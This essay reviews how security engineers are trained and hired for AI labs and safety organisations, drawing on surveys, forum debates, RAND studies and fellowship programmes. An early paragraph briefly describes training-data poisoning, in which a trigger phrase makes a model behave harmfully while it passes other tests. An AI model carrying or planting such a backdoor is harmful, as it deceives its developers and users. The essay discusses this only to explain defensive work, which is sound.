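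A week or two seems enough to teach a security engineer the basic ideas. The engineer already understands how files, accounts and suppliers' software can go wrong, so it won't take long to explain what model weights are, which machines hold them and who might want them. Engineers can also study much of the further material on their own. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a study of how people regard attacks that fool or corrupt ML models, participants mentioned learning about the subject from online courses, blogs and social media.

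Attacks on the models themselves take longer to understand. An engineer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually find and replace the faulty lines. But if someone has poisoned a model's training data so that a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour, there is no faulty line to find, and the model may pass every test that doesn't include the phrase. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems. Evidently, neither experience in incident response nor knowledge of AI was enough on its own.

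Security red teams attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI brings new kinds of failure, which call for new threat models and techniques, and that these teams should draw on the expertise of people who already test AI systems. It expects the teams to adapt, as they have to earlier changes in software, though with considerable research and investment. If that is right, an experienced red-teamer can move into AI security but will need AI specialists as colleagues for some time.

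Security engineers who join a lab probably take longest to learn how its training systems work. Suppose an engineer from a bank proposes that two people must approve every attempt to read the model weights. A similar rule protected the bank's payment keys and caused little trouble. But a training run on thousands of chips may stop several times a day when a chip fails, and each time the system has to reload the weights before it can continue. Under the new rule, expensive machines would sit idle at night while someone looked for a second approver, and researchers would soon find a way around the rule. A good design would let the training system reload the weights automatically and stop everyone else from using the same route, but the engineer can't design that without knowing how the system works.

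People mostly learn this by working on such systems, and few companies have them. That explains why Chaver lists deep experience of ML infrastructure as a separate shortage and 80,000 Hours says people with both kinds of knowledge are rare. The shortage suggests that security experts can't learn every part of the AI side in a few months. An engineer from a hyperscaler would have less to learn than one from a bank, since large cloud data centres pose many of the same problems.

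Young people from the AI safety community don't have much advantage over experienced outsiders here, because they have usually never run a large training cluster either. They do start ahead on the basic ideas, which outsiders can pick up in a week or two, and on understanding what an organisation is trying to prevent.

That understanding can be surprisingly hard to pass on. A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organisations couldn't simply explain their unusual needs to the people they hired. The reply described a company with altruistic goals that had hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that could stop it achieving its mission. The company explained its motives and culture clearly, but the contractors still wrote the sort of security policy that reassures business customers, and told staff to follow it so that they wouldn't be the reason the company lost a sale. Many companies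 claim to care about their mission more than money, so the contractors understandably didn't take the explanation literally.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had a similar experience with consultants, and with experienced candidates who didn't readily adapt to unfamiliar threats. These are only a few cases, and some involve contractors, who had less time to learn what the client wanted than a permanent employee would have. An employee who wrote the wrong policy could write a better one a few months later, if someone at the organisation knew enough about security to notice the mistake.

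## Gaining experience first: where to work and for how long

Employees can learn from a mistake only if somebody notices it. Beginners make the most mistakes, so they most need colleagues who know enough about security to catch them, and small organisations working on catastrophic risk often have nobody like that. So although newcomers can become the senior people the field lacks, they should spend their first years somewhere else.

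In the January 2023 review for 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield advised beginners to spend their first few years in whichever job would teach them fastest, and only then to look for an employer whose work was especially important. Bloomfield reasoned that many high-impact organisations are too small to mentor anyone across a range of technical subjects. At a company with mature security, a beginner sees good practice and can ask experienced colleagues what is feasible. Technology companies and financial firms have the better reputations for mature security.

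Suppose a 23-year-old becomes the only security person at a ten-person biosecurity charity and requires everyone to log in with a hardware key. Two researchers lose their keys while travelling, so the beginner emails them temporary passwords. Soon all the staff know they can get around the rule by sending an email, and before long an attacker may know it too. At a bank, the same beginner would have found an existing procedure for lost keys and a colleague who remembered the fraud that led to it.

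Clinton, then a security manager at Google, was more open to small employers. They wrote that if they were 22, they would give an effective altruist startup three to five years to succeed before trying for a top-paying technology company. But Clinton also told graduates not to dismiss an offer from a top-paying company, and acknowledged being an anomaly because they had no degree. The comment was about software engineers in general, who depend less on experienced colleagues than security staff do because they get quicker feedback from their work.

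### Google, the NSA or a security firm

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind jobs at Google and other large technology companies, and "maybe" at government agencies such as the NSA, the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, and GCHQ, its British counterpart. A commenter who had run security at the startup Reserve agreed about Google but was much less sure about government. The commenter expected senior government posts to be valuable, but thought junior staff would have less choice of problems and fewer good mentors.

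One of the post's authors replied that this was roughly why they had written "maybe". One advantage the author saw was that people with a strong security clearance might learn classified information about how to repel state hackers. Contracting avoids some of the drawbacks. Someone can join a defence company such as Raytheon, get a clearance there and do security work for the government at considerably better pay.

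The case for government experience looks stronger now than it did in 2019. Chaver counts national security among the scarcest backgrounds, and the labs now recruit from the intelligence services. But this evidence is about people who already have years of such work, so it doesn't show whether a graduate's first two years at an agency will be any good.

A disagreement in the comments under Bloomfield's review illustrates what people can learn in government. Bloomfield thought air gaps, which separate a network completely from the internet, were impractical for AI research because it needs a great deal of outside data. Bloomfield had also heard from experts in industrial control systems that staff end up bridging the gap with infected USB sticks. A commenter who had spent more than six years in security, partly in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), had written software inside a working air-gapped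 network. The computers there blocked USB sticks, and people had to follow a set procedure to move data. The IDF network may have needed far less outside data than an AI lab does, so Bloomfield could still be right. But if labs ever build the isolated facilities that RAND describes, they will want people who have worked in one.

The commenter from Reserve judged jobs by whether they offered good technical mentoring, real attacks to respond to, practice at attacking systems, and experience persuading non-technical colleagues to accept security measures. Large technology companies don't always provide the last of these, because their jobs can be so specialised that another team deals with the people who have to fix the flaws. One reader counted at least ten security teams at their large employer. Zabel and Muehlhauser's side advised that reader to look for varied work that involved very capable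 attackers and some new solutions. Five years checking one encryption library would be poor preparation for a head of security, though it might suit a hardware security specialist quite well. The commenter had learned a lot from being in charge of all security at Reserve, but warned that most startups don't take security seriously.

The same commenter recommended top security firms, naming Trail of Bits, NCC Group and FireEye. These firms work for many clients, so a junior employee may see more attacks and more kinds of systems in a year there than in five years at one ordinary company.

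General consultancies can be much worse. Hans Waschke-Wischedag, who had spent a year as a junior in security at a large consulting company, described the work on the EA Forum in 2022. On a typical project, a consultant asked whether the client had installed a particular product and, if it hadn't, reported that the system was highly insecure. On other projects, consultants scored a client's security from 1 to 5 by impression and then did elaborate arithmetic with the scores. Waschke-Wischedag mainly learned to make slides and get through the administration faster, and guessed that one colleague in ten thought of risk in terms of probability.

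Waschke-Wischedag pointed out that this was one person's experience of five projects, but several commenters had similar stories, including a former client who had received only paperwork, some of it useful. Waschke-Wischedag recommended self-study instead, such as securing a home network or entering capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. Self-study builds technical skill cheaply, but it doesn't teach people how to persuade researchers to follow rules.

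### Whether attacking teaches defending

Waschke-Wischedag advised becoming a hacker, and the commenter from Reserve also thought nothing could substitute for learning to attack a system. In 2023, the commenter with IDF experience cautioned against spending *years* on attack as preparation for defence. They didn't call it a definite mistake, but thought people sometimes drifted into it without deciding to. Bloomfield, whose view was closer to this, thought defensive jobs were ideal for gaining broad skills, and said that people who test defences for a living may see less of the whole organisation and of how hard it is to put fixes into practice.

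These people differ mostly about how long to spend on attack. A tester who breaks in through a forgotten server writes a report and moves on. The defender then has to find out who owns the server, discover that the payroll system depends on it, and keep it safe until somebody can replace it. A year of testing teaches a future defender to look for forgotten servers, but a fifth year teaches little about how to protect a system that can't be replaced right away.

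Some jobs, such as Anthropic's offensive hardware post, require long experience of attacking systems. Chaver thinks that outside organisations developing new protections also need people who can attack those protections as skilfully as a state would. For a future head of security or incident responder, a short spell on a red team seems enough. Red team jobs aren't easy to find, since only very large organisations employ their own red teams. Most other red teamers work for security companies, where they have little say over which clients they help.

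### The book club and the 18-month programme

In March 2023, Clinton offered the effective altruism community part of the training that had worked for their own team. Clinton had led infrastructure security for Google's Chrome browser for three years, and their team defended against state hackers and malicious insiders. Some members already had security skills when they joined, and Clinton retrained others over 18 months who were strong general software engineers with an interest in security. Clinton called the programme successful but didn't say how many people had started or finished it.

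The community got an online book club for the reading from the first five months. The club would read *Building Secure & Reliable Systems*, a dense manual of Google's practices. Starting on 1 April, members would meet for an hour every two weeks to discuss two chapters, for about 11 meetings over 22 weeks. Clinton would lead each meeting, choosing themes from the chapters and allowing five to ten minutes for each.

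Clinton estimated that each pair of chapters took one to two hours to read, so the whole course required only 22 to 33 hours. When a reader asked how that could amount to five months of a training programme, Clinton explained that the reading covered the theory. Trainees at Google had also practised, and had shadowed experienced staff during security reviews. Book club members would have to practise on their own, and Clinton warned that the club alone wouldn't be enough to change careers.

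Clinton expected members to have about three years of engineering experience on real systems, though someone with a master's degree in computer science might manage without it. When a reader asked which parts would be beyond recent graduates, Clinton answered, "Unfortunately, all of it." The discussions would move quickly from abstract ideas to working systems and the organisations that run them.

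Graduates can understand the book. *Reliability, Security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on its first chapter, repeats the example of an electronic lock in a power cut. A lock that opens lets people escape from a fire, while one that stays shut keeps out a burglar who has cut the power. They can understand that in a minute, but an engineer with three years' experience may also remember a night when the login system failed shut and locked out the only people who could repair it, and would have an opinion about what the company should have done.

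Three years of engineering followed by 18 months of training makes about four and a half years between starting a first job and doing competent work on a security team. The people who followed this timetable were good enough for Google to hire and had experienced colleagues around them throughout, and they were not necessarily senior security engineers by the end of it.

There is almost no evidence of what the book club's members did next. Clinton joined Anthropic as its first chief information security officer in April 2023, the month of the first meeting, according to Databricks. The Stack later reported that Anthropic had given that post to Vitaly Gudanets, formerly of Netflix, and kept Clinton as deputy. The AI Security Forum's website lists Wim van der Schoot, who had prompted Clinton to organise the club, as a security engineer at Anthropic. Neither job shows that the club could train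 newcomers, because Clinton was the teacher and van der Schoot had already commented on a draft of Bloomfield's review before the club began. Readers later asked how the first round had gone and whether there would be a second, but got no reply. The club is therefore evidence of what an experienced manager thought training required, but not of whether this version of it produced any security engineers.

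### Engineers who don't specialise in security

By 2024, people at effective altruism conferences were often asking Bloomfield how to retrain in security. That May, Bloomfield answered that many of them shouldn't. Too many specialists wouldn't be ideal even for security, because an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff. Experienced engineers know the fundamentals, and Bloomfield thought they could build robust systems better than Bloomfield could.

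For example, an infrastructure engineer might set up a charity's servers to install updates automatically every night and make every login expire after twelve hours. A stolen password is then much less useful, and nobody has to remember to install the updates. A security specialist without such a colleague can only list the servers that need updating, and has to repeat the work each month.

Bloomfield argued from experience and offered no data, but the labs' hiring is consistent with the argument. For one security engineering role, Anthropic asks for 5 to 15 or more years of *software* engineering on critical systems. Chaver's list of shortages includes people who know AI infrastructure in depth. Someone three years into a cloud computing career may therefore become useful to a lab sooner by staying in that field than by starting again as a junior security analyst.

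The argument is strongest for small organisations, which may have no good engineers. A frontier lab already employs plenty of them, but it still needs someone to interview an engineer who has downloaded files they shouldn't have.

### How long expertise takes

The most detailed study of how large employers get security experts, *Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014), is now twelve years old. This RAND study examined the American labour market, with an emphasis on national security. It drew on interviews with people at five government organisations, five educational institutions, two security companies and a defence firm, as well as one outside expert. It found a shortage mainly in the top 1 to 5% of the workforce, the people who can detect a skilled state intruder or find the hidden flaws that such intruders use. These experts could often earn more than $200,000 a year. Those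 who did were more likely to be in their thirties than their twenties, because that pay also required abilities such as management.

Libicki and colleagues thought that drastic measures to produce more experts would take five to ten years to work. Libicki told Dark Reading, in *Ending Cybersecurity Labor Shortage Will Take Time*, that someone tempted into the field in 2010 wouldn't be ready until 2015. The RAND study also cites an estimate by Michael Assante and David Tobey that becoming a capable professional takes at least 10,000 hours of practice, or about five years of full-time work. These figures are all experts' judgements, and nobody had followed a group of trainees to see when they became good.

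The study predicted that the shortage would resolve itself as more students graduated, but recruiters still struggle to fill the top posts. However, people who entered the field in 2014 now have twelve years' experience, more than most of the labs' senior adverts require. A lab that hires one of them benefits from training that another employer paid for.

Libicki's five years is close to the timetable of Clinton's programme, but neither is long enough to prepare someone for the labs' senior posts. More years don't guarantee a top job either. Clinton described six stages in a software engineer's career, from a new graduate who needs direction to an executive, and thought most people finish around the third, leading a small team. Someone at that stage is senior enough to supervise juniors, but a plan to produce heads of security has to start with many more people than there are posts to fill.

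Armed forces and intelligence agencies seem to be the exception, because they give demanding security work to very young people. The best-known example is Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit that relies heavily on conscripts just out of school. American agencies have been more open about their methods. The table summarises Libicki and colleagues' 2014 descriptions of how three large American employers trained their own staff, with Clinton's programme for comparison.

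| Employer | Whom it chose | Training |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mostly new graduates; 80% of hires were at entry level | Internal schooling, lasting up to three years for some |
| Defence contractor with about 100,000 staff | The most talented of thousands of employees who had taken a two-week course | Further courses, ending in six to nine months of focused training |
| US Air Force | Recruits who passed a computing test, with more hand-picking for the less routine jobs | Intense but narrow training for defined tasks |
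| Google, Chrome infrastructure security | Strong software engineers with an interest in security | 18 months of reading, practice and shadowing |

The contractor's nine months is less impressive than it looks, because half its employees were already scientists or engineers and it could pick the best from thousands. The NSA put similar effort into selection, with 80 full-time recruiters, 300 people who recruited alongside their main jobs, and about 1,500 more who helped with hiring in some way. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, was developing an aptitude test modelled on the armed forces' test for finding recruits who will learn languages easily. These employers were looking for a particular kind of curiosity, often in people who had taken a computer apart at home to see how it worked, and the contractor would take an English graduate who had that curiosity.

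The Air Force also shortened its training by dividing its security staff into two groups and giving one of them strictly defined duties. Its managers were fairly satisfied with the results, but Libicki and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Air Force didn't need top experts or hadn't realised that it did. It was also using more civilians than Cyber Command's guidelines called for, perhaps because it couldn't find enough capable people in uniform. Fast military training evidently can produce people who do a defined job well, but that falls far short of producing someone who can decide whether to shut down a computing cluster in the middle of the night.

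The NSA's three years of schooling is evidence against the 2019 worry about poor teaching in government, at least for the recruits who receive it. The agency can give them that much training because few of its people leave. Smaller employers in the RAND study feared that anyone they trained at great expense would leave for a competitor. AI labs have the same problem, with rivals nearby who pay just as well. A lab could copy the NSA's aptitude tests and narrow jobs, and the analyst on watch during a suspected theft has roughly that kind of job. Sparing instructors would be harder, because labs are short of the people who could teach.

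Newcomers also cannot learn everything they need before joining a lab. Libicki and colleagues doubted that part-time reservists could do most defensive work, because defenders need to be familiar with the particular systems under attack. Some of what a newcomer learns at a bank must likewise be specific to that bank's systems, which is another reason to prefer the hyperscalers and a reason to leave a first employer once the learning slows down.

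In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours urges beginners to start in AI security as soon as they can because the work is so time-sensitive. It no longer tells them to spend their first years at a mature organisation. Beginners who follow the new advice will enter the field much sooner, but many will lack the experienced colleagues Bloomfield wanted them to find first.

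## Whether junior entrants have been useful

Starting early makes more sense if beginners contribute while they learn, or at least save their colleagues as much time as they take up. They might do so in an ordinary company's security team, in an AI safety organisation, or in the lab posts that are hardest to fill, but success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. There is decent evidence about ordinary companies, some about AI safety organisations, and very little about the lab posts.

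### In ordinary security teams

In December 2024 ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 929 hiring managers in Canada, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US for its *2025 Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report*. 56% said entry-level staff typically need four to nine months of training to handle tasks independently, and 81% said they need less than a year. ISC2 calls people entry-level in their first year of security work and junior for the next two.

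That is much faster than Clinton's 18-month programme at Google, probably because the managers had a lower standard in mind. They were thinking of separate tasks, and they also selected the level of experience that each task required. ISC2 (2025) gives the most common answers for people in their first year:

- writing up processes and procedures (43% of managers)
- handling alerts (35%)
- producing reports (32%)
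- controlling physical access (30%)
- training other staff in security awareness (29%)

About half of the managers chose harder tasks for people with one to three years' experience, including intrusion detection, backup and recovery, and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). For the same group, 51% chose handling alerts. In total, 86% thought that someone in their first three years could handle alerts, so a lab could reasonably have a junior analyst on watch at night.

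The managers were less positive about first-year staff. Fewer than half thought a first-year employee had enough experience even to write up procedures, and only 18% thought so for cloud security, which is closer to what a lab needs. Forensics, which means reconstructing what an intruder did from the traces left behind, was the only task that more managers would reserve for experienced staff (43%) than give to people with one to three years' experience (40%).

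ISC2 sells certifications, and its report encourages employers to use entry-level certificates to find promising beginners, so it benefits if employers think beginners are quick and cheap to train. The sample also leans towards satisfied employers. Managers could take part only if they had entry-level or junior staff on their teams, and 94% had hired some in the previous two years. A manager who had tried beginners and given up on them would probably not have qualified. The managers also gave their own impressions, and nobody measured what the beginners produced.

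The reported training costs look too low. For entry-level staff, 45% of managers put the cost at $1,000 to $4,999 and 31% at less than $1,000. If a senior engineer's time costs $100 an hour, $4,999 covers about 50 hours, or roughly two hours of supervision a week for six months. The managers probably counted courses and exams but left out most of their senior colleagues' time.

That time is scarce in ordinary companies too. Managers rated mentoring among the most effective ways to train beginners, but half of the organisations didn't offer it. ISC2 found that 36% blamed a lack of people able or willing to mentor and 32% a lack of time.

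Some newcomers clearly do well. Pursuit, a charity that trains people for technology jobs, placed three trainees at the investment firm Blackstone. One of them, Lili Huang, built a tool for detecting vulnerabilities that several departments now use. Pursuit chose these examples to promote its work, so they don't show how typical such success is. Still, together with the survey, they are good evidence that beginners can be useful in security. Most seem able to do routine work within a year if someone has time to teach them.

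### In AI safety organisations

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety. He found many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire were limited in how many juniors they could take on, because each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of the work suffered.

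Many organisations therefore hired only people who could work with little supervision. Because they couldn't risk a bad hire, they relied heavily on whether someone they trusted had already worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations did have enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from doing so.

The interviewees also thought senior engineers gained far more from AI tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer can see that AI-written code is badly designed and tell the tool what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

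Teichman's report summarises impressions from organisations that MATS Research selected, so it can't show how common these problems are. MATS Research also has an interest in showing that fellowships help people get hired, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard juniors are to absorb, since its own programme produces them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence, describes the same imbalance, though it relies partly on these interviews. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. Employers quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* report a similar imbalance in operations and management, where motivated juniors may be plentiful but experience takes years to acquire.

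The interviews were mostly about technical AI safety research, so most of the interviewees weren't hiring for security. The shortage of supervisors probably applies to security as well, and may be worse there. If a junior security engineer sets up a firewall badly, an intruder may get in, which is more serious than the week a junior researcher loses to a bad experimental setup. A junior with access to the model weights is also one more person for a spy to approach. The interviewees' observations about AI tools should apply to security engineering too, since much of that job is programming.

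The extreme selectivity of research organisations seems less likely to carry over to security. Research organisations want people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions without constant guidance. An analyst who follows a written procedure for handling alerts doesn't need that ability. The security industry has also long divided its work into levels, and a lab with dozens of security staff has more possible supervisors than a small nonprofit.

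MATS Research distinguishes research jobs at frontier labs from jobs turning that research into working products. Labs tend to fill the product jobs with their own engineers, because the work requires years of software experience and nobody can learn it outside a lab. Most of the security posts described earlier also involve a lab's working systems, so outsiders probably face much the same barrier.

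Job adverts fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. It classes 6% of these, or about four jobs, as open to early-career applicants, and 46% had senior titles. The person who made the count gives only a GitHub account name, bg820, so readers can't judge it by reputation, but the rules for the count are public and can be checked.

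According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), a program collects the adverts from the organisations' own hiring systems. It counts a job as open to early-career applicants if the title contains a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advert asks for no more than two years' experience. Words such as "lead" and "manager" mark a job as senior. Close to half of the openings fall into neither group, such as a plain "Research Engineer" job with no stated minimum experience. The 6% therefore covers only jobs clearly open to beginners, and the share that would accept a good beginner may be much higher.

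Like Zurek's count of job postings, this one probably misses many senior jobs that employers fill without advertising. The sample is also small. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), three organisations account for 51 of the 69 openings, and one of them, Goodfire, for 24. Only 11 adverts state a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum is four.

AIS Hiring Snapshot found nearly the same early-career share at Anthropic, but that figure covers the whole company, not just security. Job adverts also can't show how well the juniors already working there have done.

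### When a junior becomes a net gain

A team that is short of staff can still be right to refuse a willing beginner. Suppose, as an invented example, that a senior security engineer works 40 hours a week and takes on one junior. In the first month, the senior spends 12 hours a week explaining the systems and checking the junior's work, and each week the junior produces only what the senior could have done in two hours. The junior then improves quickly. All figures in the table are in hours of the senior's time, with each month counted as four weeks.

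| Month | Hours spent supervising, per week | Hours of work the junior saves, per week | Weekly gain or loss | Running total at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | −10 | −40 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | −6 | −64 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | −2 | −72 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | +2 | −64 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | +6 | −40 |
| 6 | 5 | 14 | +9 | −4 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | +12 | +44 |

From the fourth month, the junior saves the team more time each week than supervision takes. By then the team has lost 72 hours, which it doesn't fully recover until the seventh month. If the junior leaves for a better offer after six months, the team will have lost a little time by hiring them.

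Staggering junior hires leaves the senior more time for their own job. Three juniors who start on the same day take up 36 of the senior's 40 weekly hours in the first month. If they start three months apart, supervision never takes more than 23 hours a week.

Harder work also delays the gain. Suppose the junior needs the same supervision but saves only half as much time each month, and neither figure improves after the seventh month. The team then doesn't save time overall until month 13. An AI lab that is short of supervisors might reasonably prefer to let a bank or a technology company train juniors for their first year.

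Counting hours also treats all of the senior's work as equally valuable. A junior who takes over ten hours a week of reviewing who has access to which files frees the senior for decisions that only the senior can make. But if the senior has no routine work to hand over, supervising the junior takes time from those decisions from the first day, and the table overstates the junior's usefulness. Juniors therefore help most on teams whose senior staff still do a lot of routine work.

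### In the scarce lab roles

Nobody seems to have published an account of someone who took up security because of the community's appeals and then held one of the labs' hardest-to-fill jobs. The Google employee who started a rotation in 2019 never told the forum how it went. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic in its early days, can't count as a success for the 2019 appeal, because Zabel and Muehlhauser thank Ladish for feedback on it.

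This silence is only weak evidence that the appeals failed. People who guard valuable secrets have good reason not to describe their careers online, and someone who entered the field in 2019 may only now be reaching a senior level. The 2019 post, however, invited interested readers to fill in a form run by 80,000 Hours, and a Facebook group for the same people followed that December. Someone could have counted how many of them still worked in security five years later and published the number without telling attackers anything useful.

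Anthropic pays its AI Security Fellows $3,850 a week for four months of mentored research, and says it considers people "regardless of previous experience". In earlier cohorts of its fellowship programme, over 80% of fellows produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) later put the share receiving offers at 25% to 50%.

Anthropic made these offers after watching the fellows work, so they are the best available evidence that a lab has found newcomers worth employing. The company has also kept the programme going. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, advertises places starting in January 2027 that require no PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience.

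But Anthropic gives no separate figures for security fellows, and a programme can be open to beginners but select few of them. Anthropic's description of a strong candidate includes experience of attacking systems and rewards for reporting real vulnerabilities. Four months may also be too short to judge whether someone can work independently. Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects often fail to distinguish people who can work alone from people who do well under close supervision.

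The fellows' work also differs from the senior security jobs that labs struggle to fill. Fellows mostly use public models and services rather than Anthropic's internal systems, and the security track concentrates on finding vulnerabilities and studying how AI could help attackers. In one earlier project, according to Business Today, AI agents found flaws worth millions of dollars in smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money. That result is useful and may well lead to a research job, but it doesn't show that the fellow could run the response to a theft of model weights.

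Bootcamps provide even less evidence. The first AI Security Bootcamp ran for four weeks in London in August 2025. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) invited AI safety researchers and engineers near the start of their "journey into security", and expected both students and professionals. The second, in April 2026, lasted a week and had 10 to 12 places. One version of *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* (2026) asked for security professionals with at least five years' hands-on experience. Another version left out the five-year minimum but was still for experienced people. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* is also for experienced people.

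The organisers published no results for the first group in either announcement, and they didn't say that the beginners in London had done badly. They may have decided that a week was too short to teach security from scratch, or wanted to attract people who were in Singapore for the security conferences held around the same dates.

AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* still accepts people with no security background. It is free and lasts two to six weeks. On a typical day, participants discuss a famous attack and then spend hours building the protection that might have stopped it. The organisers hope participants will learn to judge proposals for protecting AI systems and help plan against skilled attackers. Those are sensible aims for an AI researcher who needs to work with a security team, but the organisers give no figures on what participants did afterwards.

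The best-known success rate for AI safety training comes from MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that MATS is unusually prestigious, that other programmes may do worse, and that very few programmes train people for AI security. A high placement rate for researchers therefore can't make up for the lack of evidence about security staff.

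### The work that suits juniors best

The case for juniors is strongest for work where a mistake is easy to notice and undo, or where someone senior has already made the difficult decision. A commenter under Bloomfield's review contrasted convincing the chief executive that staff should install only approved browser extensions with getting the blocking software onto a hundred employees' computers within a week. The second job needs patience and some technical skill, and a junior can do it well.

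Bloomfield made a similar distinction about contractors, saying they can be a good choice for a specific technical task that needs little judgement about the organisation's mission, such as installing a security product. The comparison with juniors is limited, because a good contractor has expertise that a beginner still has to learn.

Juniors can also build tools. In the hypothetical theft described earlier, an automated account that tested small parts of a model could read every file of the newest model. A junior could write a program that lists the accounts with access to far more files than they have read in the past three months. A senior engineer could check the program in an afternoon, and an error in the list would do no harm as long as nobody removed access automatically. With good AI tools, the senior engineer might now write the program in less time than it takes to explain it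 to a junior. Somebody would still have to ask the team behind each listed account why it needs the access, and this may be the more valuable part of the junior's work.

Beginners are most likely to know something their senior colleagues don't if they specialise narrowly. Someone who has spent a year on one method for proving what software a chip is running may understand that method's weaknesses better than a hardware specialist with fifteen years' experience of other systems. The hardware specialist still has to decide whether the lab should rely on the method, but can do so with better information. This is one reason research fellowships suit juniors better than most operational posts do. Fellowships also carry less risk, because a failed experiment wastes only time and computing power, and the fellow never needs access to the lab's own secrets.

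Even writing up procedures, the task managers most often gave to first-year staff, can matter a good deal at a lab. After an incident, a junior who was on watch can draft a playbook that would let the next analyst cut a connection without waiting for the incident commander. The commander still has to correct the draft and decide how much authority to give analysts.

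## Whether commitment to the mission adds something experience does not

A good junior analyst from a bank could draft that playbook too. Training people from the community makes more sense than hiring from the wider profession only if concern about catastrophic risk changes how someone does the job in a way that a good briefing can't. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected motivated people to choose better priorities. Bloomfield went further in a 2023 review, saying that someone who understands an organisation's cause can have much more impact than another potential hire. Standard security advice serves profits and regulations, so an organisation with other aims has to adapt it.

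### Hiring professionals and explaining the job

Much of the case for the career depended on this claim, as the reader who asked why organisations couldn't simply explain their needs had noticed. If it was wrong, organisations working on AI safety or biosecurity could hire professionals with little interest in either.

Bloomfield replied that security is hard to measure and takes a lot of judgement about what the organisation is for. Contractors can easily repeat what they did for their last client and miss what the current one needs. The altruistic company's contractors, for example, wrote policies to reassure customers, which is what many clients want.

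Bloomfield's other example was a conversation with the security chief of a large technology company about the difficulties AI startups face and the damage a leak of powerful technology could do to the world. The chief recommended, among other things, that AI labs buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The chief agreed, but their initial reaction was that nobody could sue the lab for that anyway. Bloomfield thought the chief was unused to considering risks beyond a company's success and survival, rather than callous.

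The advice is sound if the company's losses are the only ones that count. If a lab spends $500 million training a model and an insurer pays out $500 million when someone steals it, the lab has recovered its money, but the payout does not reduce the danger to everyone else.

Neither example shows that the community has to develop its own experts. The security chief accepted the objection in one conversation, so explaining seems to work when someone is there to object. The contractors had less reason to believe what they were told than an employee who sees the chief executive turn down a customer to protect sensitive data.

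A briefing covers only the decisions somebody foresaw. Suppose a new head of security ranks forty weaknesses by how much each could cost the company. A flaw in the billing system comes third, and a test account that can read the model weights comes nineteenth. The head of security may sincerely agree that theft of the weights would be a disaster for the world and still rank the weaknesses this way out of habit. Someone who had worried about that theft for years would probably notice that the test account was too low on the list, but so would a colleague whose job was to check it.

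Caring about the mission doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, either. Bloomfield's review opens with Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose staff presumably cared a great deal about winning. An aide recognised a fake password warning as an attack but told a colleague it was "legitimate". The aide later said this was a typo for "illegitimate". Russian intelligence got into campaign chair John Podesta's account and took about 60,000 emails. An experienced security team would have tried to limit the harm one wrong word could do.

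### An advisory group, or someone inside

The reader found Bloomfield's reply helpful, but suspected it meant the community needed relatively few security people. If experts had the skills and merely didn't "get it", a consultancy could advise organisations on managing contractors and help the contractors understand their clients, without doing the technical work itself. As a comparison, the reader thought it was great that some people think about mental health in the context of doing good, but wouldn't tell many people to train as psychiatrists for that reason.

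This would save a lot of training. If an adviser needed one week in every three months to brief an organisation's contractors and check their plans, one adviser could serve about a dozen organisations. Otherwise, a dozen people would each have to spend years learning security.

Another commenter suggested solving the problem for one or two organisations before trying to serve ten. The commenter thought it healthy for one person inside each organisation to be personally responsible for security, with the power to make decisions and enough knowledge to judge other people's advice. Consultants often aren't responsible in that sense. The commenter could also imagine a trusted consultancy that helped organisations hire a competent head of security.

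For a frontier lab, the commenter's point about responsibility seems decisive. If data is leaving the company in the middle of the night, someone has to cut the connection and answer for that decision later, and an outside adviser can do neither. But the person responsible doesn't have to come from the community. A lab could appoint a veteran from a cloud company, with a deputy who has thought hard about catastrophic risk and reads every plan before it is final. A security team of sixty might need four or five people like the deputy, and could hire the rest mostly for skill.

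The attitude of an organisation's leaders may matter more than that of its security staff. Bloomfield's review warns that many organisations have security teams mainly to comply with regulations and standards, and that security professionals often realise they are achieving very little. Even a deeply committed head of security would achieve little if the chief executive overruled them before every launch.

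### What employers might mean by commitment

An employer that asks for commitment may want someone who will accept lower pay, worries about the right threats, will stay in the job, or can keep secrets. People can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

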